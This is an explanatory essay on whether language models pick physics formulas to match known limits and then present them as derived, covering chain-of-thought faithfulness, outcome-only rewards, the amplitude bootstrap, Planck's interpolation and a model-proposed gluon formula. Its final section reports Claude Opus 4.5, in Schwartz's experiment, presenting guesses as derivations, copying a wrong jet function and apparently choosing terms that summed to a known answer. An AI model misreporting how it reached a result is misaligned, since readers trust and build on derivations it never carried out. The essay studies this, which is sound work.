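# Do language models reconstruct physics formulas from known limits instead of deriving them?

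## What it means to reconstruct a formula from its limits

A language model reconstructs a formula from its limits when it chooses an expression because it matches the formula's known behavior in special situations, without calculating it from the laws and assumptions in the question. The model can then surround the expression with text that reads like a calculation. A formula chosen this way can pass the checks physicists routinely apply to a new result and still be wrong.

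### Derivations and limiting cases

A derivation is a sequence of steps from stated premises to a result, where each step follows from earlier ones by mathematics or a physical law. For example, OpenStax's *28.6 Relativistic Energy*, a section of a college textbook, derives relativistic kinetic energy from the work-energy theorem, under which the net work on a body that starts from rest equals its kinetic energy. In relativity, a body of mass $m$ has energy $mc^2$ at rest and $\gamma mc^2$ at speed $v$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. The net work equals the difference between these energies, so the kinetic energy is $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$. This derivation does not use the Newtonian formula $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$.

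A derivation requires more than a correct final formula. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from theoretical physics research, tests whether models can derive published formulas. A solution must reach the correct final expression and also handle conventions, normalisation and the conditions under which the formula applies.

A limiting case, or limit, is the form a formula takes when a parameter becomes very small, very large or otherwise special. At speeds far below $c$, $\gamma$ is close to $1 + v^2/2c^2$, and the relativistic kinetic energy reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. As $v$ approaches $c$, the energy grows without bound. A quantity's asymptotic behaviour is how it behaves as it approaches a limit. The intermediate regime is the range between the limits, where no simple limiting formula holds. The low-speed formula is badly wrong at high speeds. For an electron at $0.990c$, it gives 0.251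 MeV, while the relativistic formula gives 3.12 MeV, about twelve times as much.

Physicists often know what must happen in an extreme case before they have solved the general one, so they use extreme cases to test results. This kind of test is called a limit check. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) use the example of a body falling against a drag force proportional to its speed. After a long time the drag balances the weight, so any proposed formula for the velocity must approach the constant value $mg/k$, where $g$ is the gravitational acceleration and $k$ the drag coefficient. Hofmann and colleagues surveyed 31 physicists at one university about five such strategies, including limit checks. The respondents rated the strategies as indispensable tools, at 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

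Hofmann and colleagues also make clear that passing a check can prove little. The period of a simple pendulum should not depend on the mass of the bob and should grow with the length $l$ of the string. The correct formula, $2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$, meets both expectations, but so does $a\sqrt{l/g}$ for any positive number $a$. Catching a wrong factor requires something like an interior check, which compares the formula with a known value, usually computed numerically, at a point in the intermediate regime.

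*Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes a classroom practice in which students first derive an expression and then compare it with their intuition for extreme cases. The comparison is informative because the derivation could have produced an expression that failed it. If someone instead picks a formula because it reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ at low speed, checking that limit afterwards adds nothing.

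### Chains of thought and verifiable rewards

A language model generates text in small pieces, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Its chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. The model can use these written steps as scratch paper, for example by working out an integral on one line and using the result on the next. But the answer need not depend on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and others in which the reasoning was "performative", continuing long after the model had settled on its answer.

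Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which an automatic check scores a model's outputs and high-scoring outputs become more likely. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, this way on problems from atmospheric science. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and a program earned a reward of 1 if running it produced the correct answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of the quantity that such training minimises:

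$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

Here $y$ is the model's output, $y^*$ is the reference answer and verify is the automatic check, so the first term falls as the average score rises. The second term, with weight $\beta$, penalises the trained model $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that in the usual setup the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a calculation and a lucky guess that reach the same answer get the same reward. Developers can score the intermediate steps instead, but the scorer is then typically another learned model, with biases that training can exploit. A false positive is a solution that a check accepts even though its reasoning or its formula is wrong.

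### The behaviour and its three parts

Three things must hold together before a transcript counts as a case of reconstruction presented as derivation:

- Agreement with remembered limits determines which formula the model writes.
- The written steps do not calculate that formula from the premises.
- The text presents the formula as the outcome of a derivation.

Suppose a model is asked for the kinetic energy of a fast particle and does not carry the work-energy argument through. It has learned in training that the energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ at low speed and grows without bound near the speed of light. The expression $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma mv^2$ fits both limits, so the model writes a few lines about relativistic momentum, adds "simplifying, we obtain", and states this expression. At $0.8c$, however, it gives $0.533\,mc^2$, a fifth below the correct value of $0.667\,mc^2$.

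A more demanding reader could catch this error without testing the formula between its limits, by checking how fast the energy grows near $c$. The invented formula grows at half the correct rate there. For a research-level formula, perhaps nobody knows the asymptotic behaviour well enough to make this check, and a few limits alone rarely determine a formula.

Under this definition, a reconstructed formula can be correct. A model could fit an expression to the known limits and get the right formula without calculating it in the transcript.

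Two of the three conditions are much easier to establish than the third. Anyone who can follow the physics can check whether the steps produce the formula, and the claim to have derived it appears in the text. But the text may not show why the model wrote this formula rather than another. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a long collider-physics calculation in December 2025, complained of "guesses that it pretended to derive". His phrase describes the missing calculation and the claim of a derivation, but not where the guesses came from.

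### Four things that look similar

Plain recall of the whole answer is the hardest alternative to distinguish from reconstruction. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) warns that models may resort to memorised solutions when they meet a new variant of a familiar problem. In a transcript, a recalled $(\gamma-1)mc^2$ would appear complete and correct after steps that are insufficient to derive it, perhaps with a remark that this is the standard result. As in reconstruction, the model may still present it as derived. But an accurately recalled formula is correct in the intermediate regime as well as at the limits. Changing a premise or convention in the question can also help distinguish the two, since a recalled formula is likely to appear in its textbook form despite the change. Recall is the likelier explanation for a famous formula, so a correct one with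 missing steps is weak evidence of fitting to limits.

A model may also take a formula that holds in one limit and use it everywhere. Ran and colleagues give the example of radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that added carbon dioxide causes. A linear formula is accurate for small increases in concentration, but for a doubling it gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the appropriate logarithmic formula gives 3.71. In a transcript with this error, the model names the standard formula, inserts the numbers, does the arithmetic correctly and reports the value that the inapplicable formula yields. In the electron example that value would be 0.251 MeV. This differs from reconstruction because the model relies on one limit instead of building a formula to satisfy several. A check at the opposite limit would expose the error.

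Physicists often start from an openly stated guess called an ansatz, a trial form with undetermined coefficients that are then fixed by conditions the answer must meet. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory with worked reference solutions. One problem asks for the propagator of a massive vector field, a function that describes how a disturbance in the field travels. The reference solution introduces the trial form with "We can make the following ansatz" and writes the propagator as the sum of two terms, each multiplied by an unknown function. It then finds both functions by substituting the sum into the equation that defines the propagator. This is a derivation because the conditions that fix the functions come from the premises of the problem. A model could instead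 fix its coefficients from limits alone, which would be reconstruction, but it would not be passing the formula off as derived if it told the reader that the result was a conjecture.

An ordinary algebra error differs from reconstruction because it occurs at an identifiable step in a calculation. On another QFT-Bench problem, about a Higgs field coupled to a vector field, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra chose an appropriate method but overlooked the normalisation of the Higgs field. It wrote the square of the Higgs mass as $4\lambda^2v^2$ instead of $2\lambda^2v^2$ (where $\lambda$ is a coupling and $v$ a constant field value), and the mistake carried through to the final answer. A reader can correct that step and follow the rest to the right result, whereas a reconstructed formula has no such step because no calculation leads up to it. Algebra errors also have no particular tendency to preserve the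 known limits. A wrong formula that satisfies every well-known limit and fails only in between is therefore more likely to have been reconstructed than one that fails everywhere, although an algebra error can produce the same pattern by chance.

### Process faithfulness and derivational support

A chain of thought can be judged separately on process faithfulness and derivational support. Process faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a widely used definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, on which a faithful account "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". According to the paper, the text can fall short by including reasoning that played no part or by omitting something that did. Derivational support is whether the written steps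 justify the answer, regardless of how the model reached it.

A chain of thought can have derivational support without process faithfulness. Suppose a model has already settled on $(\gamma-1)mc^2$ from memory and then writes out a valid work-energy argument for it. The argument supports the formula, but it is not how the model got it. A chain of thought can also be faithful without derivational support. If a model writes "I chose this expression because it matches both limits", and that was its reason, the account is accurate but does not justify the choice. Reconstruction presented as derivation has neither property, since the steps do not yield the formula and the text misreports where it came from.

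*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) formalizes part of this. In a faithful trace, information flows from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, whereas in an unfaithful one it can bypass the chain of thought. The paper calls a chain of thought sufficient when it determines the answer, and notes that a sufficient chain need not cause the answer. Sufficiency is a weaker property than derivational support, though, because a text that only states the formula determines the answer without justifying it.

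The two properties also call for different evidence. To test process faithfulness, researchers interfere with the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists such tests, including inserting errors into the chain of thought and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably did not produce it. Derivational support can be judged by a competent reader from the response alone. Liu and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness", but it measures support. A second model, Claude Opus 5, reads each response and judges whether the final answer follows from the steps shown. Even this is difficult to judge. On a sample of 60 responses, the model agreed with human experts about support in 73% of cases, compared with 98% for whether the answer was correct.

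No published experiment found so far isolates the whole behaviour. Such an experiment would have to vary the limits available to a model while keeping the rest of the problem fixed, test whether the formula changes to match, and confirm that the written steps never calculate it. Schwartz's account and QFT-Bench provide evidence about answers that the written steps do not produce, and Ran and colleagues measured a related error, the misuse of familiar formulas. None of the three shows that a model produced a formula because it agreed with the limits.

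## Why known limits rarely fix a formula, and when they do

Two formulas can match the same known limits at both ends of their range and still differ in between. This happens easily, as with the mean energy of a quantum oscillator.

### The oscillator and its rivals

A quantum oscillator, such as a vibrating molecule, takes up energy only in whole lumps of size $h\nu$, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $\nu$ is the frequency. At temperature $T$, the quantity $x = h\nu/kT$ compares the size of a lump with the thermal energy $kT$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Statistical mechanics gives a state with $n$ lumps the weight $e^{-nx}$. Leaving out the zero-point energy, which the oscillator keeps even at absolute zero, the mean energy in units of $kT$ is

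$$u(x) = x\,\frac{\sum_n n\,e^{-nx}}{\sum_n e^{-nx}} = \frac{x}{e^x - 1}.$$

At high temperature, $x$ is small, the lumps are too small to matter, and $u$ approaches its classical value of 1. At low temperature, $x$ is large, the oscillator rarely picks up even one lump, and $u$ falls off as $xe^{-x}$.

Someone who remembered these two facts but not the sums might write $(1+x)e^{-x}$. This equals 1 at $x=0$, and for large $x$ it is close to $xe^{-x}$ because the 1 in the bracket is small compared with $x$. It therefore has the right leading behaviour at both ends. At $x=2$, however, it gives 0.406, about 30% more than the exact value of 0.313.

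A sharper limit check catches it. For small $x$ the exact formula is $1 - x/2 + x^2/12 - \dots$, while the rival is $1 - x^2/2 + \dots$, with no term in $x$ at all. Anyone who knows the first correction, $-x/2$, can reject the rival. But this only moves the problem along by one step, because the following formula passes the sharper check too:

$$e^{-x}\,\frac{1 + (b+\tfrac12)x + bx^2}{1+bx}$$

For every positive $b$, the formula has the right value at $x=0$, the right first correction and the right leading behaviour at large $x$. But at $x=2$ it gives 0.293 for $b=0.1$, 0.361 for $b=1$ and 0.400 for $b=10$. A reward based only on the limits would score every positive choice of $b$ as correct, while checking the numerical value at $x=2$ would rule out almost all of them.

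In general, we can construct rivals like these by adding $c\,h(x)$ to the correct formula, where $c$ is any number and $h$ vanishes at each end faster than the last term that the check covers. For the oscillator, one such function is $h = x^2e^{-2x}$. Near zero it behaves as $x^2$, so a check on the $-x/2$ term doesn't detect it, and at large $x$ it is far smaller than $xe^{-x}$. Setting $c=1$ raises the value at $x=2$ to 0.386, and setting $c=-1$ lowers it to 0.240.

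Even matching every term in the expansions at both ends would not determine the formula. The function $e^{-x^2-1/x}$ vanishes faster than any power of $x$ near zero. At large $x$ it vanishes faster than every term in the exact formula's expansion, $x(e^{-x} + e^{-2x} + \dots)$. Adding it to the exact formula therefore changes no coefficient at either end, but at $x=1$ it raises the value from 0.582 to 0.717, an error of 23%. One could exclude this term by requiring the answer to equal its own power series around $x=0$, as the exact formula does. But that requirement concerns the form of the answer and has to come from somewhere other than the limits.

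### Counting conditions against coefficients

The family with the parameter $b$ comes from a wider trial form, or ansatz:

$$e^{-x}\,\frac{1+px+qx^2}{1+rx}$$

The value at $x=0$ is already right, so three unknown coefficients remain. Matching the first correction at small $x$ requires $p - r = \tfrac12$, and matching the leading behaviour at large $x$ requires $q = r$. These two conditions leave one coefficient, $b$, free.

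A third condition fixes the last coefficient, but the resulting formula is still wrong. The next term at small $x$ is $x^2/12$ in the exact formula and $bx^2/2$ in the family, so $b$ must be $\tfrac16$. This gives the only formula of this form that meets all the conditions. At $x=2$, however, it gives 0.305 instead of 0.313, because no choice of $p$, $q$ and $r$ turns the ansatz into $x/(e^x-1)$.

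A fourth condition shows that the ansatz is wrong. At large $x$, multiplying the exact formula by $e^x$ gives $x$ plus terms that vanish exponentially, with no constant term. For the family, the constant is $1 - 1/(2b)$, which is zero only when $b = \tfrac12$, and that value violates the previous condition.

| Formula | Coefficient of $x$ at small $x$ | Coefficient of $x^2$ at small $x$ | Constant after multiplying by $e^x$, at large $x$ | Value at $x=2$ |
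|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1/2 | 1/12 | 0 | 0.313 |
| $(1+x)e^{-x}$ | 0 | −1/2 | 1 | 0.406 |
| Family, $b=1/6$ | −1/2 | 1/12 | −2 | 0.305 |
| Family, $b=1/2$ | −1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Family, $b=1$ | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.361 |

Partial knowledge fixes a formula only if the ansatz contains the answer and there are at least as many independent conditions as unknown coefficients. Any remaining conditions can be used to test the ansatz. If they contradict the solution, the ansatz was too narrow.

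Physicists face this problem when they can calculate a quantity for a weak interaction and for a very strong one, but not in between. Honda (2014), in *On Perturbation theory improved by Strong coupling expansion*, studied formulas that join two such expansions in the interaction strength $g$. The standard choice is a Padé approximant, a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients come from the expansions. Honda also allowed the ratio to be raised to a fractional power. The number of coefficients equals the number of conditions, so the expansions determine the formula once someone has chosen the power, but they don't determine which power to choose. Honda calls this the "landscape problem" and notes that adding terms such as $e^{-g-1/g}$ would also change the formula without changing either expansion.

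Honda's first test case is an integral with a known exact value, $\int e^{-y^2/2 - g^2y^4}\,dy$ over all real $y$. Two of his joining formulas each have five coefficients, fixed by the same terms of the expansions at the two limits. One is, up to an overall factor, the tenth root of the reciprocal of a fifth-degree polynomial, and its worst error is 1.9%. The other is the square root of a quadratic over a cubic, and its worst error is 0.085%, about 22 times smaller. He also found a formula that used fewer terms than the tenth root but came closer to the exact answer, so matching more terms at the limits did not guarantee a better formula between the limits.

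These errors are small, and Honda reports that joining formulas usually do better in the intermediate regime than either expansion, so a formula built from limits can be a good approximation. He also proposes choosing the candidate that stays closest to the two expansions over the ranges where each is reliable. This criterion worked in most of his examples, but he expects the whole approach to fail for quantities that go through a phase transition. The criterion also selects only an approximation, while a question that asks for a derivation usually requires the exact formula.

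Adding other kinds of knowledge does not necessarily remove the ambiguity either. *S-duality invariant perturbation theory improved by holography* (2016) reports an "enormous number" of candidate formulas that match the weak-coupling expansion, respect a symmetry relating weak to strong coupling, and agree with results from a dual theory of gravity.

### The amplitude bootstrap

Known limits do single out answers to very hard problems in one area of particle theory, the calculation of scattering amplitudes. Physicists use a scattering amplitude to compute the probability that colliding particles produce a given outcome. They usually calculate the amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams. Each further order of precision adds a loop, which requires another integral over unobserved momenta, and the number of diagrams grows factorially with the number of loops (Cai, Merz and colleagues, 2024,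 *Transforming the Bootstrap*).

In the amplitude bootstrap, physicists write down the most general expression of the kind they expect, rather than calculating Feynman diagrams, and then use symmetries and limits to eliminate the wrong candidates. *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes, Chapter 5* (Papathanasiou, 2022) describes the cornerstone of the method as a finite space of functions "expected to contain" the answer. Most of this research concerns planar $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric relative of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong nuclear force.

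Dixon, Drummond and colleagues (2014), in *Bootstrapping six-gluon scattering in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, explain how this works for six gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. After they divide out a part that is already known, the unknown part depends on just three variables. They assume that it belongs to a class called hexagon functions. Each hexagon function has a "symbol", a sum of words spelled from an alphabet of nine algebraic expressions, and at $L$ loops the words have $2L$ letters. Nine letters form about 43 million eight-letter words. But only 5,897 independent combinations of them are symbols of hexagon functions, so at four loops the answer has 5,897 unknown coefficients. The physicists then impose one condition after another and count the coefficients that remain:

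| Condition imposed | Two loops | Three loops | Four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol belongs to a hexagon function | 75 | 643 | 5,897 |
| Symmetry under exchange of the three variables | 20 | 151 | 1,224 |
| Symmetry under reflection (parity) | 18 | 120 | 874 |
| Vanishing when two gluons become parallel | 4 | 59 | 622 |
| Leading logarithms close to that limit | 0 | 26 | 482 |
| Restriction on the last letter | 0 | 2 | 113 |
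| Limit of widely separated outgoing gluons | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| First power correction near the parallel limit | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second power correction near the parallel limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At two loops, no coefficients remain free after the fifth line, so the four conditions below it serve as cross-checks. The three-loop column shows why the conditions have to be independent. Two coefficients are free before the limit of widely separated gluons is applied and two remain free afterward, so at that point the limit adds nothing to what the earlier conditions required. The four-loop calculation needs the last line. It also has 68 further coefficients, which multiply constants that the symbol does not record, and the physicists fixed those by applying the same conditions to the full functions.

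Limits constrain the formula more here than they do for the oscillator, partly because each one carries more information. The oscillator's energy depends on one variable, so each term of its expansion at either end supplies one number. The six-gluon function depends on three variables, so taking one to its limit leaves a function of the others, which a candidate must match at every point. The terms near the parallel limit come from a separate exact calculation. The list of candidates is also finite from the start, which rules out additions like $e^{-x^2-1/x}$.

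The result can be correct only if the list contains the answer. A proof that it does would make the result a derivation, but Dixon and colleagues had no such proof and based their assumption on the simple form of the known two-loop result. Prlina, Spradlin and Stanojevic later proved part of what is needed in *All-loop singularities of scattering amplitudes in massless planar theories* (2018). They determined where a large class of singularities can occur in six-particle amplitudes of such theories, at any number of loops, and found that the locations match the nine letters exactly. This supports the alphabet but does not prove that the amplitude is a combination of hexagon functions. For larger numbers of particles, even the alphabet was uncertain. According to *Solving Scattering in N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2022), no reliable method then existed for predicting the letters beyond seven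 particles, which made the bootstrap harder to use there.

A recent calculation in QCD itself started from a better-justified ansatz. Carrôlo, Chicherin and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD*, took their functions from earlier direct calculations of the relevant Feynman integrals, partly by members of the same team. For the algebraic factors that multiply these functions, they relied on a well-supported conjecture about where the factors come from. The ansatz had 2,412 unknowns, and the consistency conditions, including the behaviour when two or three gluons become parallel, left exactly one solution. The result covers only the symbol of the most complicated part of the amplitude. Carrôlo and colleagues regard the existence of any solution as strong evidence for the ansatz, since so many conditions could easily have contradicted one another, as the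 third and fourth conditions did for the oscillator.

Near the end of their paper, they ask how much a function that matches the true amplitude in every relevant limit could differ from it elsewhere, but they leave the question open. For the oscillator, the difference can be arbitrarily large because $c$ can be any number. For an actual amplitude, it depends on what else we know about the function.

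### Planck's interpolation

Physicists guess too, which is the obvious objection to treating reconstruction as a fault. The bootstrap rests on assumptions that nobody has fully proved, some of them bold. *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (2023) obtains a six-particle amplitude at eight loops by assuming a relation between it and a simpler three-particle quantity. Lecture notes published as *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) say that this relation "remains an observation", with no known physical explanation. But the 2023 paper states the assumption in its title and treats the existence of a solution as a test of it.

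The most famous guess of this kind produced the oscillator formula. In the late 1890s Max Planck was looking for the law that gives the energy of heat radiation at each wavelength and temperature. In his Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory*, Planck (1920) recalls working with a quantity $R$, the reciprocal of the second derivative of an oscillator's entropy with respect to its energy. Wilhelm Wien's existing law implied that $R$ was proportional to the energy, and Planck believed for a long time that this held at all energies because it was so simple. Then new measurements in the infrared showed that at large energies $R$ was proportional to the square of the energy.

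Planck now had two limits, and in October 1900 he joined them by adding the two terms. In modern notation, with $U$ for the oscillator's mean energy and $S$ for its entropy, his guess was

$$R = \left(\frac{d^2S}{dU^2}\right)^{-1} = -\,\frac{h\nu\,U + U^2}{k}.$$

Since $dS/dU = 1/T$ and $U$ must grow without bound as the temperature does, one integration gives $U = h\nu/(e^{h\nu/kT}-1)$. Dividing by $kT$ gives $x/(e^x-1)$, where $x = h\nu/kT$.

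Other formulas also fit the two limits. Planck could have added a term to $R$ proportional to $U^{3/2}$, which would be negligible next to $U$ at small energies and next to $U^2$ at large ones but would lead to a different radiation law. He chose the simplest sum and was right, although he had earlier trusted Wien's law at all energies because of its simplicity and been wrong. In the lecture he concedes that physicists cannot always decide with confidence which of two formulas is simpler.

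Planck said that even if his formula proved perfectly accurate, it would have only the limited value of a "happily chosen interpolation formula", so he looked for its physical meaning from the day he found it. In December 1900, after what he called the most strenuous weeks of his life, he presented a derivation based on Ludwig Boltzmann's connection between entropy and probability. It required him to count the ways of distributing energy among oscillators in units of finite size.

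Planck worked towards a formula he already knew, much as a model might when it writes steps leading up to a remembered answer. But his steps did produce the formula, and other physicists could examine them. The steps also gave the formula's constants a physical meaning, which led to a new test. Planck used the constants to calculate the elementary electric charge as $4.69\times10^{-10}$ electrostatic units. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger later measured $4.65\times10^{-10}$ by counting alpha particles.

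### The gluon formula

In February 2026 a language model made a similarly open guess, though a much smaller one. The problem concerned gluons at tree level, meaning the simplest diagrams, which have no loops. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin along its direction of motion. Physicists had generally taken the amplitude to be zero when only one gluon has minus helicity. In a review, for example, Papathanasiou calls this straightforward to show. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) contains one version of the argument, in which the amplitude is proportional to the square of a gluon's four-momentum, and that square is zero for a massless particle.

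*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that the argument fails when the momenta satisfy a special alignment condition, which the paper calls half-collinear. The condition requires complex momenta or a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions, so real gluons in ordinary spacetime cannot satisfy it.

The human authors worked out the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons, and the last of these had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), its model GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to short products for the case in which one minus gluon decays into plus gluons. It then noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number $n$ of gluons:

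$$A_{1\cdots n} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1} + \mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the amplitude without some standard factors, and each sg is a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, determined by the momenta. The first sign in each bracket compares gluon $m$ with its neighbour, and the second compares gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to $m$. Each bracket, divided by 2, is therefore $1$, $0$ or $-1$, and so is the whole product.

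GPT-5.2 Pro guessed this formula by extending a pattern from four cases that people had calculated in full, whereas reconstruction from limits starts from approximate behaviour in limiting cases. Four cases do not determine a formula for every $n$. Adding a wrong term multiplied by $(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)(n-6)$ would leave all four unchanged, because the product is zero at $n = 3, 4, 5$ and $6$. The formula therefore needed a proof, for the same reason that Planck's did.

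An internal OpenAI model, a version of GPT-5.2 with additional software around it, worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. One check used the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer and is equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams. The published proof starts from this recursion and shows that, for this decay, all its terms vanish except one, which is the product above.

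Another check used Weinberg's soft theorem, which requires that when the last gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude must reduce to the one for $n-1$ gluons, multiplied by $\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n} + \mathrm{sg}_{n1})$. Conservation of momentum turns the last bracket of the product into this factor. By itself, this limit check would constrain the formula only where a gluon's energy vanishes. The recursion provides most of the support for the formula because it applies across the whole range of momenta that the formula covers.

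How much the case shows about language models' abilities is a separate question. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that people identified the problem and the special alignment, while the model contributed the simplification and the pattern. In 4gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, a former researcher in the field calls the AI results there so far "student-level". Neither source disputes the formula. Physicists have since extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026).

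Guevara and colleagues introduce the formula as a conjecture and credit it to GPT-5.2 Pro. They ask "How sensible is this guess?" and devote the rest of the main text to proving it. Planck likewise called his formula an interpolation and kept working until he could derive it. Schwartz complained about a different behaviour, in which the model presents a guess as a derivation. If GPT-5.2 Pro had put the same formula at the end of a page of algebra that did not lead to it, the formula would have been just as correct, but a reader who trusted the algebra would have seen no need for a proof.

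## What physicists found in the transcripts of real calculations

Schwartz's complaint about guesses presented as derivations came from a two-week experiment in which he tested whether text prompts alone could take Claude Opus 4.5 through a publishable calculation in quantum field theory. In a guest post on Anthropic's website, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), he describes what went wrong and quotes some of the model's replies. He also posted a flawed draft, dated 22 December, of the paper *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025), so anyone can check parts of the calculation.

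### The experiment

When an electron and a positron annihilate, their energy can turn into a quark, an antiquark and a gluon, each of which produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter measures how the particles are spread out, from 0 for two back-to-back jets to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most $C = 3/4$, when they fly apart with equal energies at 120 degrees to one another, so higher values require at least four particles.

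The simplest approximation therefore predicts a distribution that drops abruptly to zero at $3/4$, an edge known as a Sudakov shoulder. The next approximation includes the fourth particle, but just above the edge it contains terms in $\ln^2 c$ and $\ln c$, where $c = C - 3/4$. These terms grow without bound as $c$ approaches zero, which creates a false spike. Physicists remove the spike by resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from every order of the approximation. Schwartz asked for next-to-leading logarithmic (NLL) accuracy, which includes the two most important series of logarithms.

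The method depends on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into a hard function for the initial collision, a jet function for each jet and a soft function for low-energy radiation. Each function depends on an arbitrary energy scale, and its anomalous dimension is the rate at which it changes with that scale. Since the real distribution can't depend on an arbitrary choice, the anomalous dimensions must add up to zero. This consistency condition lets a physicist infer the last anomalous dimension from the others without calculating it directly.

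Schwartz picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He did not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he let himself paste in work by GPT and Gemini if it also came from text prompts. Claude, GPT and Gemini drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude kept notes on each task in a separate file. Anthropic's *Task 1.1* contains Claude's notes on *Sudakov Shoulder Resummation for Thrust and Heavy Jet Mass* (Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang, 2022), which solved the same kind of problem for two other measures of shape. Anthropic's *Task 1.2* covers the 1997 paper in which Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber first identified the shoulder.

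After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and a first draft. By 22 December the draft looked professional and its plots matched expectations, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found errors throughout. The project went through more than 110 drafts before he released the paper in early January.

### A formula from another problem

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which the rest of the paper depended. According to Schwartz, Claude had copied something from a different physical system without modifying it. The formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong.

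Claude probably copied the jet functions in Schwartz's December draft, which are identical to those in the work of Bhattacharya and colleagues and depend on a jet's total mass. Near the C-parameter's shoulder, a jet's effect depends on how far its momenta stick out of the plane that contains the three jets, so two jets with the same mass can have different effects. Schwartz told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, and it succeeded. The jet function in the final paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), measures the out-of-plane momentum.

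This episode is evidence of copying, and nothing suggests that Claude chose the jet functions to satisfy a limit. Liu and colleagues report a related error on QFT-Bench, where the stronger models sometimes substitute a familiar textbook result for the one in the question.

A known limit also failed to expose the mistake. Catani and Webber had already worked out the coefficients of $\ln^2 c$ and $\ln c$ just above the shoulder. The December draft reproduces both of them despite its wrong jet functions, and Claude presented the agreement as support for the factorization formula. The coefficient of $\ln c$ is

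$$3C_F + \frac{\beta_0}{2} + 2(2C_F + C_A)\ln\frac{8}{3}.$$

Here $C_F = 4/3$ and $C_A = 3$ measure how strongly quarks and gluons radiate, and $\beta_0$ describes how the strength of the force changes with energy. Claude attributed the three terms to the quark jets, the changing strength of the force and the geometry of the jets. It left out the soft function, although the same draft gives that function a large anomalous dimension. It also left out the gluon jet, arguing that including it would count one effect twice. Claude may have selected the terms that added up to the known answer, or it may have made a bookkeeping mistake.

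In another episode, Claude asserted at two places in a draft that soft radiation increases $C$ in proportion to its energy, with no derivation. When Schwartz made it start again, it found that a gluon of energy $\omega$ increases $C$ by

$$\delta C = \frac{3}{2}\,\frac{\omega}{Q}\,\hat k_x^2,$$

where $Q$ is the total energy of the collision and $\hat k_x$ is the out-of-plane part of the gluon's direction. The asserted version has the right dependence on energy, since doubling $\omega$ doubles the increase. But it omits the direction. A gluon emitted at 30 degrees to the plane has only a quarter of the effect of one emitted at right angles to it, and a gluon emitted in the plane has none. For thrust and heavy jet mass the soft contribution is linear in the gluon's momentum, so Claude may have copied this too, but Schwartz doesn't identify the source. The December draft contains both versions.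 One section derives the quadratic formula, and a later one uses a linear formula to choose the energy scale of the soft function.

### Coefficients that satisfied a condition

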